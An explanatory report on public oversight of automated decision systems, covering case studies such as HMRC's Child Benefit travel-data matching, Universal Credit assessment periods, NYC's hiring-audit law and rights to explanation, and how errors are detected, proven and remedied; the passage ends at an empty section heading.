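# Correcting and sanctioning wrong automated decisions: how public oversight works and where it fails

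## What counts as an error, and what it takes to hold someone to account

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about a person. Tax authorities use such systems to pick out benefit claims for investigation, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, banks to grant or refuse credit, and employers to filter job applications. Some of this software learns its rules from past data (machine learning), but much of it applies rules that people wrote. Several of the best-documented failures come from software with human-written rules.

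Governments differ on which automated decisions their rules cover. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to generative AI, provided that the software replaces or assists an official's judgment. Software that only shows an officer a score is included, even if the officer makes the final decision. This scope is much wider than that of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts only decisions that no human meaningfully reviewed. But the Canadian guide excludes software that merely automates a calculation or applies a clear statutory test, such as a minimum age of 18. The exclusion spares departments some unnecessary paperwork, but it is a poor way to predict harm, because even a simple calculation can be unlawful, as a British benefits case showed.

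Many countries have no dedicated law on automated decisions. New Zealand's Law Commission (2026) found no overarching law, standards or guidance on how the country's agencies should automate decisions lawfully. The Law Commission of England and Wales reached a similar conclusion about its own country in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), and added that public law developed to hold human officials to account.

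### Four ways for a decision to be wrong

An automated decision can rest on false facts, a faulty prediction, an unlawful rule or an unlawful procedure. Each of these errors needs a different correction, and correcting one usually does not fix the others.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, provides a large example of errors caused by false facts. In August 2025 it rolled out a scheme, piloted the year before, to suspend Child Benefit for parents who seemed to have moved abroad. The Home Office compared airline records with HMRC's list of claimants, using simple data matching and no reported machine learning. Airline records show an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border appeared never to have returned. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s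 use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the rollout. It confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records. The remedy for false data is to check the fact against a second source, correct the record and restart the payment.

A prediction can be wrong even when every recorded fact about the person is true. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Madalina Busuioc (2020) cites algorithms that predicted exam grades for university admissions and particularly harmed high-achieving students from disadvantaged backgrounds. Such a student has no false record to correct, so she needs someone to assess her own work instead of relying on the estimate. The model also needs to be retested or withdrawn.

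People also disagree about what makes a prediction "faulty". COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did and reported bias against Black defendants. The company replied that ProPublica had used the wrong standard of fairness. Busuioc recounts that computer scientists then showed the competing standards to be essentially incompatible, so someone has to choose between them before anyone can call a score wrong.

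An unlawful rule is harder to spot because the software applies it perfectly. Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, shrinks as earnings rise. Each month the software reduces the award by 63% of any employer-reported wages above a "work allowance" (£292 in April 2020 for a parent who also received help with housing costs). Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady on £472 a month, was paid on the last working day of each month, and her monthly assessment period began on the last day of the month. When the last day fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so two wages counted in one period and none in the next.

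At the April 2020 rates, two ordinary months reduce her benefit by 2 × 0.63 × (472 − 292) = £226.80. A double month followed by an empty one reduces it by 0.63 × (944 − 292) = £410.76, because the empty month's allowance goes unused. This leaves her permanently £183.96 worse off, even though every figure in the file is correct.

The government argued that software calculating awards for millions of people every month needs clear inputs and cannot work out in each case which month a wage "really" belongs to. It lost in the Court of Appeal in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), and the remedy was to change the rule and decide the old cases again. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and sent them back to be recalculated lawfully. Two of the four were made after the Court of Appeal's judgment.

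Finally, a decision can be wrong because of how it was reached. Until April 2022, Australian officials had to cut or cancel the payments of job seekers who repeatedly missed compulsory tasks. Parliament then gave officials discretion and required them to consider the person's circumstances before using it, but nobody changed the computer system to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records 964 people whose payments the system cancelled without that consideration. A similar problem arose in New South Wales, where the state revenue office had automated the orders it uses to take unpaid fines from people's money. iTnews reported in *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* that lawyers advising the state ombudsman had concluded the orders were unlawful because no authorised person had reasoned about them.

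Here the remedy is a new decision by a person with the authority to make it, who considers what the law requires. This gives a job seeker who had a good reason for missing an appointment the first chance to have that reason considered, even though the outcome may be the same and the exercise can seem pointless to the agency.

### Why a systematic error is not just many small ones

A clerk who mistypes one figure in a hundred harms people more or less at random, and a colleague who opens the file has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. When an automated system has a fault, everyone in the same position gets the same wrong result, and rerunning the case repeats it, so consistent results are very weak evidence that a decision was right.

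Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how little agreement between configurations of the same model tells us about whether their answers are right. She had eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and it differed from the human one. Even on the questions where all eight agreed, accuracy was no higher than 79%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, human coders make mistakes too, and sorting questions by topic is very different from stopping someone's benefit. Still, asking the same system again clearly doesn't provide an independent check on its first answer.

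The people affected are badly placed to notice an error, because each of them sees only one letter or one odd payment. A parent on Universal Credit whose payment is low one month and high the next may well blame herself for not budgeting. The Australian cancellations went on for about two years after the change in the law, and the agencies' own quality checks did not catch them. HMRC's error came to light within weeks, but it was unusually visible because payments stopped at once for thousands of families, who rang up and talked to the press. Individual appeals are a weak way to detect such errors, since an appeal can correct one person's decision and leave the software running for everyone else.

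One advantage of a repeated fault is that it can often be undone in bulk. After HMRC reinstated a payroll check, it automatically restored payments to around 40% of the eligible claimants by mid-November 2025, without waiting for each of them to prove where they lived.

### What accountability requires

Finding an error does not oblige anyone to act on it. That requires accountability, and the usual starting point for defining it is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens thought the word had become a catch-all for good intentions, so he defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

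Under this definition, publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. Consulting the public before a launch is not enough either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a penalty, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The term is broad enough that a department could count as having faced consequences if it received only a week of bad press.

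Busuioc took the definition's three stages (information, explanation, consequences) and asked what happens to each when an official relies on a machine-learning system. The actors who must give an account are still human: the firm that supplies the system, the managers who buy it and the officials who use it. They have to explain both how the software produced its output and what the official then did with it, and both are difficult. Even the engineers who build a deep neural network may be unable to trace how it reached a result, and suppliers invoke trade secrecy for much simpler models. Programs designed to explain a complex model only approximate it. Officials also tend to defer to the machine. Without a diagnosis of the failure, nobody can sensibly impose a penalty or put things right for the person harmed.

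Her example of missing information is a criminal case from Wisconsin. The trial judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a man to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Neither the defendant nor the court had seen the method behind the score, which was a trade secret, so he could say that the score was wrong about him but could not show why. The state's supreme court found no breach of his right to due process.

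Questioning can fail even where a forum has real power. A cross-government board approved HMRC's travel-data scheme based on a pilot in which staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then dropped that check because it judged the work too complicated for the temporary staff it had hired. No rule required HMRC to tell the board, so the board never had occasion to ask about the change.

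New York City's law on AI in hiring requires employers to disclose that they use such systems and to publish audit results. It does not require them to act on what an audit finds, as Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Comes After Harm?*, so an employer can publish evidence of bias against a group of applicants and keep using the system.

Busuioc's remedy is to prefer models that people can read, at least where the stakes are high. The case is strong for COMPAS, which uses 137 variables, because researchers matched its performance with models using two or three. Readable models would have done little for the British parents or the Australian job seekers, though, because those systems were already simple enough for people to understand. HMRC's problem was that it had appointed no single senior official to answer for the scheme, and junior staff made the key changes without much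 challenge.

### Correction, redress and sanction

"Consequences" covers correction, redress and sanctions. Correction means stopping or changing the faulty system and reversing its decisions. Redress gives the harmed person a new decision, a refund, compensation or an apology. A sanction penalises the organisation or official responsible.

In an invented case, a town council's software counts a lodger's rent twice and cuts Amina's housing support by £40 a month. Correction alone would mean that the council repairs the software and cancels the old deductions in its files, but writes to nobody and pays nothing back. Redress alone would mean that Amina complains and gets her £40 and an apology, while the software keeps cutting her neighbours' support. A sanction alone would mean that the council pays a regulator's fine but neither repairs the software nor repays Amina.

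Organisations most often respond to AI failures by making a statement. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to classify what followed 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI failures. The organisation responsible made some kind of statement in 51% of cases, but only 15% involved any remedy, 6% compensation and 4% the withdrawal of a product or feature. The database relies mostly on news reports, so it misses private settlements and quiet repairs, and the true figures for remedies are probably higher. Still, under-reporting seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

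Some writers add a further remedy, a guarantee that the wrong will not happen again. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) take this remedy from work on public services, where it includes better training, new monitoring and full disclosure of what went wrong.

### Who can demand what

No single oversight body can usually deliver all of this. Powers differ between countries, but the general pattern is as follows.

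| Body | What it can demand | What it can order | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as a data protection authority | Documents, explanations, access to systems | Changes to a system, or a halt | Fines, which normally go to the state |
| Court or tribunal | Evidence from the parties | Cancellation of a decision, or a fresh one | Damages, where the law allows them |
| Ombudsman | An agency's files and reasons | Usually nothing; it recommends | Can recommend compensation |
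| Public auditor | Accounts, records, performance data | Usually nothing; it recommends | None for individuals |
| Parliament | Testimony from ministers and officials | New law; pressure on ministers | Can fund a compensation scheme |

The bodies that investigate most freely tend to lack enforcement powers. Bovens observed that ombudsmen and audit offices expose failures and leave it to parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. The National Audit Office, for example, prepared its Child Benefit report for the House of Commons. Australia's Ombudsman, writing after the Robodebt scheme of unlawful welfare debts, concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law but could only make recommendations. The employment department accepted all of them the same day, at least on paper, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

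Courts can bind a government, but only after someone sues. Johnson brought her claim in April 2018, and the Court of Appeal ruled more than two years later, in June 2020. The Law Commission of England and Wales also considers judicial review, in which courts test whether a public body acted lawfully, "not well-suited" to automated decisions.

Since the powers are scattered, the order of work matters. Someone has to find the error and obtain the evidence to prove it before anyone can settle who must answer for it and under which law. The system has to stop or change before the agency reverses its past decisions, or the system will keep producing wrong ones. Refunds come next, then compensation for harm that a refund does not repair, such as an eviction or a ruined credit record. Fines and other sanctions follow once the scale of the damage is known. Finally, someone outside the agency has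 to check that the correction has lasted.

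## Finding out that a system is making wrong decisions

People have to notice a system's errors before they can correct them. Those affected see only their own cases, and the organisation, which holds all the files, has little reason to look for its own mistakes. The table compares the main ways people discover errors.

| Channel | What it catches | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
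| Individual appeals | Wrong decisions against people who fight them | People who give up; errors in people's favour | Clear reasons, help for claimants, someone to compare the rulings |
| Complaints to an ombudsman or regulator | Patterns across many cases | Harm that people cannot connect to software | A complaints line that works |
| Public audit | Faults in how an agency runs or polices a system | Recent changes; files outside the sample | Access to records, technical skill |
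| Registers | The existence of a system | Its performance; how staff use it | Complete entries, an outside check |
| Bias audits | Unequal results between groups | Errors that hit every group alike | Good data, an independent auditor, a duty to publish |
| Testing by outsiders | Faults that show in inputs and outputs | Office practice behind the software | Test cases or records of past decisions |
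| Staff | Dropped checks, ignored warnings | Whatever lies outside their own job | Protection from retaliation |
| Journalists | Links between scattered cases | Harm without a visible victim | Documents, people willing to talk |

### Individual appeals

Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses 100,000 claims in a year and 20% of the refusals are wrong. If only 200 people appeal and 90% of them win, the appeals correct 180 of the 20,000 wrong refusals, or 0.9%.

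The 90% success rate on appeal is much higher than the system's 20% error rate because people with a good case are much more likely to appeal. The agency may confuse the two rates, since it knows about the 200 appeals but not about the 20,000 errors. If the tribunal decides every appeal correctly, 180 of the 20,000 people who were wrongly refused appealed (0.9%), compared with 20 of the 80,000 who were rightly refused (0.025%). People who were wrongly refused were therefore 36 times as likely to appeal.

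Systems with very different error rates could produce the same appeal figures. Suppose a system refuses 100,000 claims and 200 people appeal, of whom 180 win. If 5% of the refusals were wrong, there would be 5,000 errors, and 180 wins would mean that 3.6% of the people wrongly refused had appealed. Taken alone, 180 wins and 20 losses fit any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%. Some wins are also not evidence of a fault in the software, such as when a claimant sends the tribunal a medical report that the agency had never seen.

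To measure the error rate, someone has to reassess a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. If the true rate were 20%, a sample of 400 files would normally give an estimate within about four percentage points of it. Mixing in some approvals would keep the reviewers from knowing what the software had decided. It would also reveal errors in claimants' favour, which hardly anyone appeals.

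Appeals are more useful for showing what kind of mistake a system makes. If 150 of the 180 winners had lost their benefit because of the same rule, the agency would have strong reason to suspect a systematic error. But someone has to compare the rulings to see the pattern, and a caseworker who settles appeals one at a time may never do so.

The proportions in this example match the allegations in a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. The plaintiffs were members, or are relatives of deceased members, of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Their original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the program to override patients' doctors while knowing that the program's error rate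 was 90%. It also alleges that the company carried on because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims.

According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, the 90% is the alleged share of appealed denials that were overturned. So even if the plaintiffs prove both figures, the error rate across all denials will still be unknown. But such a high success rate would be a strong reason to check the denials that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage and says the suit has no merit.

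No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true, but the suit has survived a major challenge (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

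The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the families filed it.

### Complaints to an ombudsman or regulator

An appeal tribunal normally looks at one person's case, while an ombudsman or regulator can compare many complaints and ask the agency for its files. Complaints prompted Australia's Ombudsman to examine Robodebt in 2017, well before the government abandoned the scheme, and a complaint by Uber drivers led to a data protection investigation. In both cases, the people affected knew that something had happened to them and had an idea of who was responsible.

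A rejected job applicant rarely learns whether a person or a program turned her down. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, which requires employers to tell applicants when certain automated tools will assess them and to publish yearly bias audits of those tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law.

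The New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, tested that arrangement and published the results in December 2025. His auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The helpline did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

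The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It had received very few complaints, but a helpline that loses most complaints would record few whether or not employers obeyed the law. The department agreed to fix the routing and train its staff, but declined to research why so few people complained. That seems a mistake, because better routing will help only people who already know that a hiring tool assessed them and that the city has a law about it.

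### Bias audits and testing by outsiders

Local Law 144 also relies on independent auditors, whom the employers hire. An auditor calculates the share of each race and gender group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 warrants closer review. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

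The ratio measures equality between groups, so a tool can do well on it while making terrible decisions. Software that rejected half of all good applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group. The audits also leave out age and disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. This matters because most employers rent their tools from a vendor, and usually neither they nor their auditor can see the vendor's model or training data.

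*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how many employers complied. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers, which the researchers had drawn at random from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit report or a notice to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the searches had missed something.

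The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice. The students found the search frustrating and often ran out of time after clicking through well over a dozen pages. Ordinary applicants, with no training and many jobs to apply for, would presumably do worse.

It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, but the study could not show this. An employer without a published audit:

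- may not use an automated hiring tool;
- may use one without having heard of the law;
- may have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- may still be looking for an auditor;
- may have an audit and be keeping it private;
- may send its notices by email or post;
- may have put the documents where nobody can find them.

Some of these are breaches and others are lawful. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

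The trouble comes largely from how the law defines the tools it covers. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two firms can therefore rent the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those firms could check.

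Employers choose what to publish, and a bad audit result could help someone sue them for discrimination. Such a case can cost far more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

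Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found little sign that disclosure had become common. They collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, and the 44 reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

The Cornell project also shows the limits of testing from outside. To avoid harming their own job prospects, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Researchers with access to a tool can send it two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. A benefits system is much harder to test this way, since inventing a claim is generally fraud. Outsiders then need records of past decisions, such as the COMPAS scores that ProPublica compared with records of later offending.

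### Public audit

Besides calling the helpline, the Comptroller's auditors repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations, concerning such things as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the employer had posted the results. They attributed the difference to the department's procedure, because it had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise.

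These were potential violations, and several may concern the same company, so the figures do not mean that half the companies broke the law. But the 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers that had published an audit, so the department was not looking for employers that had not published one.

It is unclear whether the department could investigate without a complaint. The Cornell researchers wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did. The department said it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not commit to a process for finding violations without complaints or to fully investigating the violations the auditors had found.

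Other regulators have similar difficulties. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) records a 2024 American workshop where researchers and officials discussed how hard it is for enforcement authorities to detect violations at scale in complex software. Regulators need tools for this but do not build their own. Participants also said that many organisations practise "symbolic compliance", in which their audit reports do not match what they do.

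Public auditors can check such reports because they can demand the underlying files, but they are slow. The Comptroller's findings came out almost two and a half years after the law took effect, and an employer may have replaced its hiring software twice by then. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### Registers

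People can't challenge an automated system they have never heard of, and a public register helps address this problem. Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 government bodies. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and readers of the register can't tell whether the missing ones use no AI or failed to report it. The students looking for bias audits faced a similar problem.

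The register's entries give each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, and the results the department expects. They give much less detail on how staff work with the software. One border tool flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry hardly explains how officers review a flag. A traveller who is wrongly flagged therefore can't learn from the entry whether the officer had to act on the flag or was free to ignore it, which she would need to know first to contest the decision.

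Das and colleagues found other omissions. Departments rarely describe how they train staff to read a system's output or recognise its failures. They often admit uncertainty when a tool is a pilot, but many other entries mention no risk of error, even for tasks such as classifying or summarising documents, where some mistakes are inevitable. Some entries understate the risk. For example, the entry for a tool that verifies identity documents uses the vague phrase "when certain criteria are met". About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

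Some systems may be missing altogether. Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visas and study and work permits, is not listed under that name, despite years of public criticism. The department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who reads about Chinook in the news and searches for it won't find it.

The researchers studied the descriptions without testing the software, so their work is evidence of what the public can learn, not of how often the systems go wrong. The fields that Das and colleagues list do not include the number of decisions each system affects, the number of appeals or the share of appeals that succeed. These would be the most useful additions for someone trying to detect errors.

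A register also depends on the honesty and diligence of the people filling it in. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year, and a state audit in 2026 criticised the city for relying on self-reporting, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city answered that its latest report listed a record number of tools. A longer list can still omit important tools, and checking it against purchasing records would be a better test of whether it is complete.

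### Staff and journalists

Staff are often the first to know about a problem. The people who dropped HMRC's payroll check knew about the change before any family lost a payment. Staff can also object before a system harms anyone. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found that unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often acted early, whereas affected individuals usually acted after suffering a loss.

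But this is weak evidence that staff detect wrong decisions. One of the paper's examples, the 2021 boycott of Project Nimbus at Google, was a protest against a government contract, not a report of faulty results. The researchers also picked well-documented disputes, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often employees notice an error and say nothing. Fear of blame is one reason for staff to keep quiet, and many see only their own part of the process. Employees who want to report an error need someone to tell outside the chain of command, and protection if their manager finds out.

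Journalists can piece such fragments together. The suit against UnitedHealth followed an investigation by STAT, a health and science news outlet. *Minnesota judge*, from InsuranceNewsNet, recounts that STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Patients could not have learned of such a target from a denial letter. If the target existed, it would weaken UnitedHealth's claim that the tool does not decide coverage, since staff would have had little room to depart from the projection.

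Reporters cannot compel anyone to hand over documents, and they need stories that people will read. An elderly patient sent home too early makes a better story than 20,000 people who each lose £10 a month. Reporters also move on to other stories. Potter, who writes about health insurance, drew attention to STAT's findings in November 2023. He admitted in September 2026 that he had never updated his readers on what had happened to the lawsuit. By then, social media posts were presenting the nearly three-year-old allegations as breaking news.

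### Signs that detection is failing

The clearest warning of wrong decisions is a small number of appeals or complaints with a high success rate, which suggests that only people with the strongest cases or the most help are getting through. An agency that issues 100,000 refusals and loses 180 of 200 appeals should not be reassured by the low number of appeals. Few appeals with few successes are somewhat better news, but only if people knew about the decision and understood how to challenge it. If complaints rise after an agency rewrites its letters, people may be noticing more errors even though the software has not changed.

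It is a bad sign when a regulator cites a lack of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong, and a worse one if it has never called its own helpline to check that it works. Another bad sign is a second reviewer finding far more problems than the first in the same files, as happened with the 32 companies in New York. Near-perfect results are suspicious where organisations can choose whether to publish them. A register is also suspect if it has no entry for a system that lawyers and journalists have been discussing for years.

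It also matters who finds the errors. If an agency keeps learning about its mistakes from newspapers, its internal checks are probably testing for the wrong thing. If staff check only whether the software followed its programmed rules, they will miss every error caused by an unlawful rule, no matter how many files they review.

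## Getting the evidence and proving the error

A person who suspects an error has to prove it, but the organisation that made the decision holds most of the evidence. A benefit claimant, for example, has a letter and some bank statements, while the agency has the data and software version it used, any notes an official made and the results for everyone else.

### Proving the error for one person

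To prove that one decision was wrong, someone has to establish what data went into the software, what rule or main factors it applied, and what the result would have been if the case had been handled correctly.

In 2015, a subpostmaster (a self-employed person who runs a post office branch) in Dalmellington, Scotland, used Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. It now expected £32,000, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Her paperwork could prove that only £8,000 had arrived, but only engineers with access to the system could prove that a frozen screen turned extra key presses into extra deliveries. Without that explanation, the missing £24,000 looked like theft or carelessness.

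People often forget to prove what the correct result would have been. If a lender has an applicant's address wrong but would have refused her anyway, it has to correct the address but doesn't have to give her the loan. With a statistical model, the natural test is to correct the data and run the case again, but this works only if the organisation has kept the version of the model that made the original decision.

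### Proving a fault in the whole system

One wrong decision could be a typing mistake. To show a systematic error, an investigator needs logs of inputs and outputs across many cases, a history of software versions, test results, and the outcomes for different groups of people.

A supplier could truthfully tell an agency that an update was as accurate as the old version, even though many individuals got a different answer. In the experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4o sorted parliamentary questions by topic, Yorke found that eight configurations were between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration.

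Even with an unchanged configuration, the label changed at least once for 5.42% of the questions over five identical runs. Rerunning a disputed case a year later may therefore fail to reproduce the decision, so the organisation has to save the original output. Yorke lost the raw outputs of her own study's April 2026 runs when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them. She had also called the model by its general name instead of a dated version, so she could not separate the effect of her settings from changes over the following five months. An agency in the same position might be unable to defend or correct thousands of decisions.

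Measured accuracy also depends on which cases a test includes. When Yorke dropped the questions on which her configurations disagreed, the measured accuracy of her main configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. Anyone reading a supplier's test report should therefore ask which cases it left out.

### Records that must exist before the dispute

Outsiders cannot examine records that an organisation never kept. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a system "reviewable" if its operators keep the records an outsider would need to assess it, covering the process from the decision to buy it to its effects on people.

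They took the idea from English administrative law. A judge reviewing an official's decision asks whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and avoided handing the whole decision to somebody else. The judge does not try to reconstruct the official's thoughts. A reviewer can ask much the same about software by looking at the factors its designers chose and the data they used, usually without understanding the model's inner workings. The table adapts their four stages.

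| Stage | Records to keep | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, legal basis, impact assessment, contract with the supplier | Whether anyone checked that the rule was lawful |
| Model building | Source of the data, choice of factors, rejected alternatives, test results | Whether the builders knew it worked badly for some people |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, version, time, what staff saw and did | What happened in a particular case |
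| Investigation | Audits, faults found, repairs, earlier disclosures | When the organisation learned of the fault |

Cobbe and colleagues argue that records of a system's use must capture what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. In HMRC's Child Benefit scheme, for example, the approved pilot included a payroll check that staff later dropped.

They also warn against recording everything, because irrelevant data can overwhelm reviewers and large stores of personal information create a privacy risk. The paper is a framework and reports no trial on a working system, so it is unclear how much all this record-keeping would cost. Some of it, such as recording the software version next to each decision, costs almost nothing.

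Even good records may not reach a judge. Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making* explains that in judicial review the court normally sees only the information the decision-maker had at the time. Canada's immigration department uses software to approve eligibility in simple files and sends complex ones to officers. An officer who sees only the harder files might gradually become more suspicious of all of them, and this would not be visible in any individual file.

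A claimant who cannot prove an error can sometimes still win by challenging the decision-maker's reasoning. In *Barre v Canada* (2022), the government had used photo comparisons to argue that two refugees were really Kenyan students who had entered under other names. The refugees suspected that it had used facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The decision-maker took away their refugee status without looking into this. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mainly because the reasons for refusing to inquire were inadequate. The refugees did not have to prove that the software had made a mistake, or even that anyone had used it.

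### Rights to an explanation

Several laws give people a right to information about decisions made about them. The most important recent ruling concerns a €10-a-month mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused the contract because the customer, known as CK, had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and another court asked the EU's Court of Justice what that phrase meant in practice.

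The answer in case C-203/22 is fairly generous to CK. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is not an intelligible explanation.

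If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this. CK may still never see the disputed part herself. She also does not learn how the company scored other people, which she would need to know to prove a systematic error.

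The right also applies only if the decision counts as automated. The Court had already widened that category in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling to include credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 86 would not have helped Danielle Johnson with her Universal Credit. It also gives no right to logs, test results or source code. Under the Act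 as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

American credit law is older and more practical. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must give the specific main reasons in that notice or on request. A reason such as "length of employment" is useful to someone whose file has the wrong start date. The official commentary on the rules suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so someone with a correct file who was refused because of a bad model learns very little.

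### Trade secrets and source code

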